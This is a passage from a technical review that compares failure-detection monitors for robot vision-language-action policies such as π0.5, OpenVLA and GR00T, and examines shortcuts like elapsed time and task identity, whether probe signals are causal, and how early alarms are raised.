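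They tested the distance, their action chunk consistency score, and VLA-FAIL, which combines the two. They also tested action-chunk entropy, STAC, and denoising loss, all with 32 samples at each step. Denoising loss measures how poorly the policy's own denoising network predicts the action chunk the policy has just produced. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, first for π0.5 and then for X-VLA.

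| Task | Distance | Chunk consistency | VLA-FAIL | Action-chunk entropy | Denoising loss | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.35 |
| Drawer | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.31 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.18 |
| Cups | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.93 | 0.41 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.98 |
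| Kitchen | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.30 |
| Stack T | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.59 |
| Mixer | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.46 |
| Average | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.93 | 0.78 / 0.48 |

Chunk consistency beat the internal distance in seven of the twelve cases, lost in three and tied in two. Its largest lead was with π0.5 on Kitchen, where it scored 0.99 against 0.62. The distance did better on Drawer with both policies. Seligmann and colleagues attribute these differences to how the robot fails. Consistency works well when the robot makes rapid, jerky movements, as in Blocks and Kitchen. The distance works better when the policy repeats the same action endlessly or falls back on a default motion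 that does not fit the situation.

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination, VLA-FAIL, is reliable across tasks. The areas in the table don't really support this, because consistency alone has a higher average with π0.5 and about the same with X-VLA. Consistency also never falls more than 0.10 below the best method for a task, whereas VLA-FAIL falls 0.25 below it on Kitchen. Part of the reason may be the way they merged the two scores into one ranking, which they say is not optimal.

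The case for combining them is stronger once each method has an alarm threshold. VLA-FAIL's balanced accuracy then averaged 85 percent, compared with 80 percent for consistency, 78 percent for action-chunk entropy and 73 percent for the distance. These averages exclude π0.5 on Cups because its published figures are identical to X-VLA's, probably by mistake. VLA-FAIL was also the steadiest method, with a worst result of 67 percent, compared with 59 percent for consistency and 48 percent for the distance.

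A second signal helps because each threshold came from only 20 successful rollouts. One unusual success among them can push a threshold so high that its signal misses most failures. This seems to have happened with π0.5 on Kitchen, where the distance signal caught 1 percent of the failures. VLA-FAIL still caught 89 percent because the consistency signal flagged failures that the distance signal missed.

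Seligmann and colleagues ran the same methods on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve over its four suites.

| Policy | Distance | Chunk consistency | VLA-FAIL | Action-chunk entropy | Denoising loss | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Consistency again beat the distance with both policies, and action-chunk entropy also beat the distance with π0.5. With X-VLA, however, the distance tended to raise alarms earlier than the heavily smoothed consistency score.

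STAC's ranking varied too much across policies and settings to judge the method from just one of them. With X-VLA, it was the best method in simulation and by far the worst on the real tasks. With π0.5, it was the worst in simulation and second-best on the real tasks, after chunk consistency. Like Römer and colleagues, Seligmann and colleagues suspect that STAC raises false alarms when a policy chooses between several good options. This explanation does not fit Cups well, since STAC had the highest score there with X-VLA even though the demonstrations include several ways to do the task.

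These experiments show that a one-class distance is not generally better than checking the robot's plans. Seligmann and colleagues did not test probes trained on failures, because they wanted a monitor that needs no failed rollouts.

### Eight rival monitors on the same splits

Podolinsky and colleagues included such probes in the broadest of these comparisons. They re-implemented eight monitors and compared them with their own probe, VLA-TuG, using the same training and test rollouts for every method. The rollouts came from LIBERO-10 with some camera views blocked, LIBERO-X, and eight tasks on a real Kinova arm.

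The tests on LIBERO-X held out tasks in three ways. The easiest test held out individual tasks. A harder one held out new combinations of familiar skills, object types and other task parts. The hardest held out a whole skill, such as pushing a button.

Of the rival methods, STAC uses only the policy's outputs, while ActProbe uses the outputs and the task description. FailureSpot reads activations but first learns from rough labels based on the consistency and size of the planned actions. The others are the two SAFE probes and three distance scores, which compare the current activations with those of past successes and failures.

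The table gives the early-detection area, on which a perfect monitor scores 100 and a random one about 20. The last column is the average for seen tasks over the five simulated settings, and all other columns are for unseen tasks.

| Method | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new task | LIBERO-X, new combination | LIBERO-X, new skill | Real robot | Seen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
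| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 69.7 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 | 61.4 |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 | – | 36.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 72.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 24.2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 | 66.7 |
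| PCA-KMeans distance | 12.9 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 20.7 | 19.4 | 37.0 |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | – | 25.8 |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | – | 23.3 |

A probe trained on activations scores highest in every unseen setting. Averaged over the five simulated ones, VLA-TuG scores 44 and the SAFE probes score 38 to 40, compared with 26 for STAC and 21 for ActProbe.

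The distance scores show that the advantage of internal signals depends on training. The Mahalanobis distance is the best method on seen tasks, at 72, but averages only 28 on unseen ones, about the same as STAC. Gu and colleagues also found that distance scores dropped more than trained probes did on new tasks. Activations seem to contain a failure signal that carries over to new tasks, but a plain distance mostly measures other things.

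The differences are more certain in some settings than in others. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the standard deviation across splits is 21 points for VLA-TuG and 15 for SAFE-MLP, so an 8-point lead means little. The new-skill result is more certain because it averages over eight held-out skills, and VLA-TuG's 17-point lead over STAC is more than twice either method's standard deviation. On the new-task and new-combination tests, every run held out the same tasks, so the small variation between runs does not show how the results would change with other tasks.

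On the real robot, no method scored much better than chance. VLA-TuG led SAFE-LSTM by less than a point, and SAFE-LSTM came out ahead when Podolinsky and colleagues set every failure onset one second later. Each run had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for setting thresholds, so the scores are noisy. The team had not saved the action chunks and could not include the output-based monitors, so the real-robot test cannot show whether activations are better than outputs.

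### Why the two rankings conflict

Two studies ranked ActProbe and SAFE-MLP in opposite orders. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues found that ActProbe beat SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks in all four settings, by 9 points on average. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, SAFE-MLP beat ActProbe in all five simulated settings, by 17 points on average. The two measures use different scales, so the sizes of these gaps are not comparable.

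Each team may have given its own method an advantage. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE with its default settings, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues searched 12 configurations of each SAFE probe and trained ActProbe with the single recipe from its code release. In both papers, the team's own method did best on average.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the order of two methods that neither team invented also reverses. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the single-sample version of STAC beat SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks, on average. Podolinsky and colleagues tried eight versions of STAC, including single-sample ones, and still found it well behind SAFE-MLP, at 26 to 38. The tests themselves must favour different signals.

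Huang and colleagues score only the first quarter of each rollout, while Podolinsky and colleagues compare alarms up to the onset of failure with alarms at any time during a successful rollout. These measures treat elapsed time in opposite ways, which matters because ActProbe takes it as an input.

A monitor that only tracks elapsed time can get a perfect AUROC and still be useless for early detection. Suppose its score is the number of steps so far divided by a time limit of 100. Successful rollouts end after 50 steps, while failed ones run for all 100, with the failure onset at step 35. In the first quarter of each rollout, failed rollouts reach a score of 0.25 and successful ones only about 0.125, so every failure ranks above every success and the AUROC is perfect. The early-detection measure requires an alarm by step 35, so the threshold can be at most 0.35. But every successful rollout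 reaches 0.5, so any such threshold also interrupts every success, and the monitor scores zero on this measure.

ActProbe also uses the robot's planned actions, so the effect on it would be less extreme. Neither team reports a version without elapsed time to show the size of the effect. If ActProbe's score tends to rise during a rollout, that rise alone could improve its place in one ranking and lower it in the other.

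SAFE-MLP's running sum also rises with time, but Podolinsky and colleagues, like Gu and colleagues before them, gave the SAFE probes thresholds that change during the rollout. These thresholds follow the average score of successful rollouts, which cancels much of the rise. ActProbe and STAC had constant thresholds, so a steady rise in their scores would put them at a disadvantage. A constant threshold doesn't handicap every method, though, since VLA-TuG also had one and still did well.

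Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to find the failure onset in each video. If the model tended to place onsets too early, the scores of monitors that respond late would drop most. To check whether this affected the results, they moved every onset later by up to two seconds. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's area rose by about 2 points and SAFE-LSTM's by about 4, and VLA-TuG kept its place in the ranking. Errors of this size are therefore unlikely to explain the conflict.

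The two papers don't test any policy on the same benchmark, and the robot fails in different ways on different benchmarks. In 37 percent of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, it acted on the wrong object, and in another 12 percent it took the right object to the wrong place. A robot can do either with smooth, consistent movements, which give an output-based monitor little to detect. On LIBERO-10, only 2 percent of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object. ActProbe did better there, scoring 32 on seen tasks compared with about 15 on LIBERO-X. But STAC scored about 24 on both, so the type of failure can explain only part of the difference.

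On LIBERO-10, the blocked cameras may also have helped the methods that use activations. A probe on the policy's backbone can detect a blocked view directly, while ActProbe and STAC can only respond to its effect on the robot's movements.

ActProbe and STAC both need successive plans to overlap. GR00T carried out eight actions before replanning on LIBERO-X, and π0.5 carried out five on LIBERO-10, but the number of overlapping actions in each team's tests is unclear. Seligmann and colleagues found that their consistency score gets worse as the overlap shrinks, although it is still somewhat informative with a single overlapping action. If the overlap was shorter in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, it would have put both output-based monitors at a disadvantage.

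ActProbe might have trailed both SAFE probes on LIBERO-X because it had less data. LIBERO-X provided only ten rollouts per task, compared with up to 50 in Huang and colleagues' tests, and ActProbe improved steadily when they raised the number from 50 to 200. But ActProbe also trailed both SAFE probes on LIBERO-10, where Podolinsky and colleagues had 50 rollouts per task.

The measure seems the most likely main cause, since it could affect every setting. Calculating both measures on the same rollouts would test this. Podolinsky and colleagues have released the activations, labels and data splits from their simulated rollouts, but they do not list action chunks, so retesting the output-based monitors would probably require running the policies again.

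### Comparisons with separately trained policies

None of these studies compares activations with disagreement between separately trained policies. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from comparisons with the novelty score logpZO. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues found that disagreement between two fine-tuned copies of one policy beat logpZO, and Gu and colleagues found that the trained probe SAFE-MLP beat a version of it. But the two studies used different policies and measures, so their results do not show whether a trained probe or an ensemble would do better on the same rollouts.

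## Does the probe read failure, or the task, the scene and the clock?

A probe can predict failure without detecting any mistake by the robot. It may recognise a task on which the policy often fails, respond to a damaged camera image, or match a starting position from its training data. Its score may also simply rise with time. Such shortcuts can produce a high AUROC in one test and stop working when the tasks, the camera or the time limit change.

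### Recognising the task

On SimplerEnv, a monitor can predict failure better than chance just by knowing the task. On the simulated WidowX arm, the policy in the *SAFE* experiments succeeded 88 percent of the time at putting an eggplant in a basket and 79 percent at laying a spoon on a towel, but only 44 percent at putting a carrot on a plate and 43 percent at stacking cubes. A monitor that ignored the robot and always output the current task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.73 over 100 rollouts of each task, counting ties as half. On the four tasks of the other simulated robot, the same method gives 0.69.

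Testing on held-out tasks removes most of this advantage. Each SimplerEnv robot has only one unseen task, so a score that depends on the task alone is the same for every test rollout and has an AUROC of 50 percent. SAFE-MLP's 84.8 percent on those tasks must come from something else, and it can't be a step count, because all SimplerEnv rollouts run to the same time limit. However, they keep running after the robot has succeeded, so the probe also receives activations from finished tasks, such as when the carrot is already on the plate. Some of the score may come from recognising finished tasks rather than failures.

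When a test pools several unseen tasks, as on LIBERO, a probe could still score higher by detecting that one of them resembles a hard task from training. Computing the AUROC within each task and then averaging would prevent this.

### Counting the steps

The time shortcut is the easiest one to build in by accident. Suppose SAFE-MLP's running sum grows by 0.5 at every step, whatever the robot does, and failed LIBERO rollouts run to a limit of 500 steps. Every failed rollout then ends with a score of 250, while a success after 300 steps ends with 150. All failures rank above all successes, so the AUROC is 1.

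Even a score that doesn't add up over time can benefit from failed rollouts being longer, if the monitor keeps the highest value. Suppose the score is independent random noise at every step, and failed rollouts last twice as long as successful ones. In any pair of one failure and one success, the highest value is equally likely to fall on any step, and two-thirds of the steps belong to the failure. The AUROC is therefore 0.67, although the score contains no information.

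Gu and colleagues cut the LIBERO rollouts of each task to equal length, so a score that adds a constant at every step would have the same total for every rollout of a task. The total could still differ between tasks. If the shortest rollout is 150 steps on one task and 250 on another, adding 0.5 per step gives totals of 75 and 125. If the policy also fails more often on the longer task, the total can help predict failure by identifying the task.

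The cut makes the test harder in another way, because it removes everything after the moment the fastest attempt succeeded. Many failures will not be obvious by then. SAFE's LIBERO results are therefore better evidence of a real signal than an equally high AUROC on full-length rollouts would be.

### OpenVLA with a blocked view

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) changed only the camera images, keeping the simulated scene, the instruction and the success rule the same. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five LIBERO-10 tasks under each condition, for 100 rollouts per condition. The robot succeeded in 57 rollouts with clean images and 17 with a black rectangle over part of the image.

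They recorded activations from inside layers 8, 10 and 16 of the policy's 32 layers. Software marked each failure at the first moment when the robot gripped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or at the time limit if none of these occurred. They trained a logistic regression on rollouts with the blocked view to pick out the last 15 steps before the failure.

The comparison method, action disagreement, randomly shifted the image by small amounts and measured how much the policy's actions varied. A third score used a single direction, the difference between the average activations of failed and successful rollouts. The table gives the AUROC for layer 16. Camera jitter moves the whole image slightly and fills the gap with black. Neither activation score was trained on images with camera jitter.

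| Score | Blocked view | Camera jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | – |

The probe did well at layer 8 too, with 0.952, but only reached 0.801 at layer 10.

These numbers are not comparable with SAFE's. They come from ranking steps within failed rollouts, so they measure how well the probe can tell when a failure is close, not how well it separates failures from successes.

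The bigger problem is that the training and test rollouts share the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The position of the visual disturbance depends on the seed, the task and the rollout's number. A test rollout may therefore be nearly a copy of a training rollout, and a probe with thousands of inputs could learn to recognise the moments that came before each failure. Mahato and Ren accept this and describe their result as separability after the fact, not as prediction on independent rollouts.

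The results with camera jitter suggest that much of the 0.972 score was specific to the training rollouts. The probe outscored the simple difference of averages by 32 points with the blocked view, but by only 5 with jitter. It still scores above chance with jitter, so it responds to something besides the black rectangle. The rectangle could not explain the original result either, because it covers the image at every step of a rollout and so cannot distinguish the last 15 steps from the others.

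Elapsed time could explain the probe's performance. When the software records a failure at the time limit, the steps the probe must pick out are the last ones in the rollout, so a step counter would rank them perfectly. Mahato and Ren do not report how many failures were recorded this way, and they acknowledge that the probe may be tracking progress through the task.

In a fourth condition, with altered colours, none of the 100 rollouts failed, although 43 did with clean images. It is hard to see why altering the colours would eliminate failures, and Mahato and Ren do not explain it.

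The probe also produced many warnings on clean images. Mahato and Ren counted a warning when two steps in a row scored above the 95th percentile of the clean scores. The layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per clean rollout, the fewest of any version they tried. Some of these may have been justified, since clean rollouts often fail too. But the threshold came from the same rollouts, so about one step in 20 was bound to exceed it, and almost any probe would produce several warnings in a rollout of a few hundred steps.

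### A monitor built from named features

If each input to a monitor had a known meaning, it would be easier to see what the monitor responds to. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to build such a monitor, called MIND. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

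x̂ = b + Σ_i α_i u_i

Here u_i is the direction of feature i, α_i ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is on, and b is a constant. The autoencoder trains without labels, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and only about 50 are nonzero at a time.

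Ahmed and colleagues then tried to match features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next". The simulator records when each concept is true. A feature was named after a concept if the concept was true in at least 90 percent of the cases where the feature fired, and the feature fired in at least 5 percent of the cases where the concept was true. It then had to pass the same test on episodes not used to choose the name, which for OpenVLA included new starting states and a new task. Some features passed, but no single neuron, raw coordinate or random direction did.

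The monitor records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on and off. A logistic model combines them into a linear score, s = w·z + w₀, where z contains these numbers for all the features. Unlike SAFE, the model is trained only on the part of a failed rollout after the failure onset, so the normal opening of a failed attempt is not labelled as a failure.

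Because the score is linear, it splits exactly into one contribution per input, w_j(z_j − z̄_j), where z̄_j is the average of z_j over successful rollouts. Suppose the feature for closing the gripper is on while the one for being near the bowl is off, and both contribute strongly to an alarm. The monitor can then report that the policy closed the gripper too early, in a short note written by a language model.

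The table compares MIND with the same kind of monitor applied to the full activations. The values are AUROCs with 95 percent intervals. LingBot-VLA, a policy with a flow-matching action expert, controls a two-armed robot.

| Setting | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.91 (0.81–0.98) | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) |
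| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (0.84–0.99) | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 (0.973–0.999) | 0.991 (0.980–1.000) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (0.52–0.67) | 0.58 (0.50–0.65) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (0.48–0.77) | 0.72 (0.63–0.81) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) |

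The two monitors perform about equally well almost everywhere. This suggests that most of the information about failure in the full activations is fairly concrete: where the gripper is, whether it holds anything, and what it will do next. A probe may not need any general concept of failure. However, MIND's best-known result, 0.991 for π0.5, came from a tree-based model rather than the linear one, so the exact split into contributions does not apply to it.

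The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. The language model correctly identified the type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record was correct for 16.

### Checking for a timer

Ahmed and colleagues did not give MIND the step number, but they still tested whether it worked as a timer by comparing it with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95 percent of successful ones. For OpenVLA, the rule's median alarm came 49 to 148 steps after the failure onset, depending on the suite, while MIND's came 17 to 28 steps after. For π0.5, the delay was 158 steps for the rule and 10 for MIND. MIND's alarms therefore depend on more than an attempt becoming unusually long.

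However, the test covers only the delay. Failed OpenVLA rollouts ran to the step limit, so ranking LIBERO rollouts by length would give an AUROC of about 1, at least as high as MIND's. The high AUROCs on LIBERO alone therefore don't show that MIND predicts failure better than a clock.

The definition of onset also depends on time. If a robot never grasps the bowl, the onset is the step by which 90 percent of successful training attempts had grasped it, unless the robot last dropped the object before then. A rule such as "no grasp by step 60" would detect many of these failures with no delay. A monitor that used the task stage and step number would be a harder baseline for MIND to beat than a simple timer.

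For LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues controlled for length by giving the monitors only the first six or eight frames, where length alone has an AUROC of 0.50. The monitors scored 0.58 to 0.72, far below their scores on LIBERO. Short openings also contain less information, so the gap doesn't prove that length inflated the LIBERO scores. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures came after both arms had grasped the pot, mostly after the frames the monitor was given.

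Alarms before the onset of failure are hard to interpret, because the monitor could be predicting the failure or just detecting a starting position from which the policy tends to fail. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, 29 to 38 percent of the alarms based on the full activations came before the onset, compared with 7 to 21 percent across the three suites for a version of MIND that combines three models. Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that MIND responds to the failure itself rather than to early differences between episodes.

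On the real robot, the intervals for both main monitors include 0.5, so neither clearly beat chance. Ahmed and colleagues tried several other versions, and the best reached 0.84 on the pot and lid, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in 8 successes. Reporting the best of several versions makes the result look better than it is, even though they had fixed the versions in advance.

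They attribute the drop to the short recordings. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failed attempt show the failure, compared with about 65 percent for OpenVLA in simulation. The small number of attempts doesn't seem to be the main cause, since MIND still reached a median of 0.86 to 1.00 on OpenVLA with equally few. But stopping failures early removes any advantage the probe got from their length, so we would also expect a drop if part of the simulation score came from elapsed time.

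### Random labels

Another control is to train a probe on meaningless labels. If it predicts failure as well as the real probe, the signal is unrelated to what the real probe was supposed to measure. Yang and Mokalla used this control with π0.5 on LIBERO in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* (ICML 2026).

Yang and Mokalla trained one set of probes to predict the direction of the robot's next movement from the action expert's activations, and another to predict the state of the gripper. They did not train either set on failure. Instead, they used summaries of the probes' outputs over a whole episode to predict whether it would fail. They did the same with summaries of where the policy's attention fell in the image.

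The direction probe's confidence was the most useful signal. The attention summaries also predicted failure, and the gripper probes did so less well. A baseline of probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful direction labels mattered. This rules out the explanation that any probe's confidence would predict failure, for instance because all activations change in long or unusual episodes.

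The probe's low confidence about the next direction may simply reflect a hesitant or inconsistent action plan, which a monitor could also detect from the commands. The result therefore does not show that the signal has to come from inside the policy. Comparing the probe's confidence with an output-based score on the same episodes would settle this.

### Decodable information and information that the policy uses

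A successful probe shows that information is decodable, meaning a simple function of the activations recovers it. The policy may still not use that information to choose its actions. Activations contain much that the network merely passes along from its inputs.

Ahmed and colleagues demonstrated this with an untrained copy of π0.5. They trained probes to predict concepts such as the arm's motion or whether the hand had grasped the lid. The median AUROC was 0.51 on the untrained action expert. It was 0.87 on the untrained backbone, because the images and joint readings still passed through the random network, and 0.998 on the trained backbone. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.87 using little more than the inputs. The test covered only these concepts, but the same control would be at least as informative for a failure probe.

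To find out what a policy uses, researchers have to change its activations and watch its behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues clamped individual features, holding each at one and a half times its highest normal value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, clamping had the effect the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Clamping other features or a random direction in activation space had almost no effect.

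In π0.5, the same experiment gave the opposite result. The feature for moving in the +x direction (along one horizontal axis) fired reliably before such movements, but when Ahmed and colleagues clamped it, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 percent. When they clamped random features, the share was 48 percent. In ordinary probes trained with labels, the directions in activation space that best predicted a movement also pointed away from those that caused it. Clamping a feature associated with −x, which was a poor predictor, sent the arm in the +x direction on every step, and the robot failed every time.

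The best direction for prediction can therefore be quite different from the best direction for control, even for something as simple as moving along one axis. Gu and colleagues' probes cannot establish their conclusion that VLAs have high-level knowledge of success and failure. In the causal test that Mahato and Ren describe, researchers would find a feature on some tasks and alter it on others. Altering it would have to change the robot's actions and outcomes in the predicted way, while random changes of the same size would not. Ahmed and colleagues came close to doing this for movements, but neither they nor Mahato and Ren did it for failure.

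An alarm can work without causal evidence, as long as its signal stays correlated with failure in the conditions where the robot will work. Causal evidence matters much more for explanations, because "the policy closed the gripper too early" is a claim about why the attempt failed.

### Training on altered scenes

Training examples that contradict a shortcut can weaken it. If a probe is trained on rollouts in which the robot succeeds despite a toy next to the bowl, it is less likely to predict failure because of the toy. Rajaprakash and colleagues applied this idea in SAFECAST by rerunning policies with distracting objects or reworded instructions.

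The altered rollouts do not remove the shortcut completely, because they fail more often than the originals. In OpenVLA's training set, 44 percent of the altered rollouts failed, compared with 18 percent of the originals. A detector that only distinguished altered rollouts from originals would have an AUROC of 0.65 on that set. This would help less in the simulated tests, which used LIBERO-Plus, because all the scenes or instructions there differ from the originals.

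The table shows the effect of using the altered rollouts to train the probe, set its threshold, or both. Rajaprakash and colleagues computed the area under the curve of true-positive against false-positive rates using only the points from nine alarm settings.

| Altered rollouts used for | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary SAFE) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
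| Training | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Threshold | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

They call this measure ROC-AUC, but its chance level is not 0.5, because the thresholds are set for false-positive rates from 10 to 90 percent. If the thresholds achieved exactly these rates, a random score would get (0.9² − 0.1²)/2 = 0.40. Under changed conditions the actual rates can be quite different, so the area depends on those rates as well as on how well the probe ranks the rollouts.

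Using the altered rollouts for both purposes gave the highest area for every policy. The gain was statistically significant for π0 in simulation and for both policies on the real robot. OpenVLA's gain was the largest, at 0.20, but was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the policy. For π0 in simulation, the average F1 score rose from 0.71 to 0.75, well above the 0.53 for raising an alarm on every rollout. For OpenVLA, it rose from 0.86 to 0.87, but constant alarms would score 0.83 because the policy failed so often. For π0 on the real robot, ordinary SAFE missed so many failures that its F1 score was only 0.17 at the strictest of the nine settings and 0.59 at the loosest. SAFECAST raised these to 0.30 and 0.67, still below what constant alarms would score.

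More variety in the training data did not always help. Combining distracting objects with reworded instructions gave the best F1 scores in simulation, but for π0 the area fell from 0.47 with distracting objects alone to 0.28 with both. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added a wider set of changes, including lighting and table textures, detection usually got worse for both policies, so training on many different scenes does not by itself teach a probe to ignore appearance.

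### VLAConf in changed conditions

VLAConf seems to handle changed conditions almost perfectly. Huang, Gu and colleagues tested it with two policies on LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus. The table compares its average Brier score with the score from always predicting the success rate for each type of change.

| Suite and policy | Constant forecast | VLAConf, before the robot moves | VLAConf, while it moves |
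|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| LIBERO-Pro, π0.5 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.033 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.041 |

On both LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, VLAConf beats the constant forecast only after the robot starts moving. The score for Zollo and Zemel's reworded prompts stayed at 0.165 for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Pro.

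These tests do not show that a monitor set up in normal conditions will work in new ones. Huang, Gu and colleagues recalibrated VLAConf on each altered suite, using labeled successes and failures from that suite. Those labels show how often the policy succeeds there and which scores go with success. An operator who moves a robot to a new kitchen would have to collect labeled rollouts there first.

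VLAConf did better in changed conditions than in normal ones, which is also suspicious because monitors usually get worse when conditions change. For OpenVLA-OFT, its Brier score halfway through was 0.107 on the standard suites and 0.033 on LIBERO-Plus.

Elapsed time could explain the low error. If the halfway point again depended on the time of first success, a rollout that succeeded after 200 steps would reach it at step 100, and a failure that ran to a limit of 400 would reach it at step 200. The step number alone would then be enough to predict the outcome. When most rollouts fail, as they did for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, identifying the failures this way is enough for a very low error.

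The version of VLAConf without the step number would test this directly, but the results for the altered suites do not include it.

VLAConf clearly failed in one test, where LIBERO-Pro changed only the wording of the instructions. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 percent of those rollouts, so a monitor that always predicted success with certainty would have had a Brier score of 0.034, the same as VLAConf's while the robot moved. VLAConf's score on another measure, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, got six times worse once the robot started moving.

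Huang, Gu and colleagues compared VLAConf with a plain timer in one experiment, on the standard LIBERO-Goal suite. Once per rollout, the monitor could hand control from π0.5 to an expert policy for a short stretch. The timer did this at a fixed step. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7 percent of 300 rollouts. Success rose to 94.7 percent when VLAConf brought in the expert in 10 percent of rollouts, and to 91.0 percent when the timer did so in 9 percent. With more frequent help, the timer did better, reaching 94.0 percent with help in 27 percent of rollouts, while VLAConf reached 92.0 percent with help in 30 percent. Each figure is uncertain by two or three percentage points, so the experiment does not clearly show which is better.

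## Does the alarm come early enough to act on?

Even a monitor that responds to real mistakes may respond too late. If it raises the alarm only once a pot is on the floor, it has recognised the failure rather than forecast it. A forecast has to come while the robot can still avoid the mistake.

An AUROC based on each rollout's highest score doesn't show whether an alarm came before or after the failure began, because it ignores when that score occurred. Suppose a robot drops an object right after step 50 of a 100-step rollout. One monitor's score jumps from 0 to 1 at step 41 and another's at step 61, and both stay at 0 in successful rollouts. Both monitors have a perfect AUROC, but only the first gives a warning before the drop. MIND, described earlier, ranked OpenVLA's failures above its successes almost perfectly on LIBERO-Spatial, but its alarms typically came after the failure began.

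*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) computes the AUROC over single steps as well as whole rollouts. It labels each step as normal or failing and measures how well the score ranks failing steps above normal ones. The step-level AUROC takes timing into account, but it rewards recognizing a failure under way over predicting one. On the failed rollout above and one successful rollout of 100 steps, a monitor that switched on exactly when the object fell would score 1. The monitor that switched on ten steps early would score 0.97, because its ten steps of warning count as false alarms.

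The early-detection area that Podolinsky and colleagues use comes closer to measuring forecasts, because an alarm counts only if it comes at or before the onset of the mistake. But it has no minimum warning time, so an alarm in the same step as the mistake counts as early. An alarm at the first step also gets full credit, though a probe could raise it by recognising a difficult scene.

A monitor often has little time to forecast a failure. When GR00T acted on the wrong object, its most common failure on LIBERO-X, the mistake began after 5.8 seconds on average. The policy ran every 0.4 seconds, so a monitor would have produced about 14 scores by then. The standard deviation was 7.2 seconds, so many of these failures must have begun almost immediately.

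### Training on the steps before a failure

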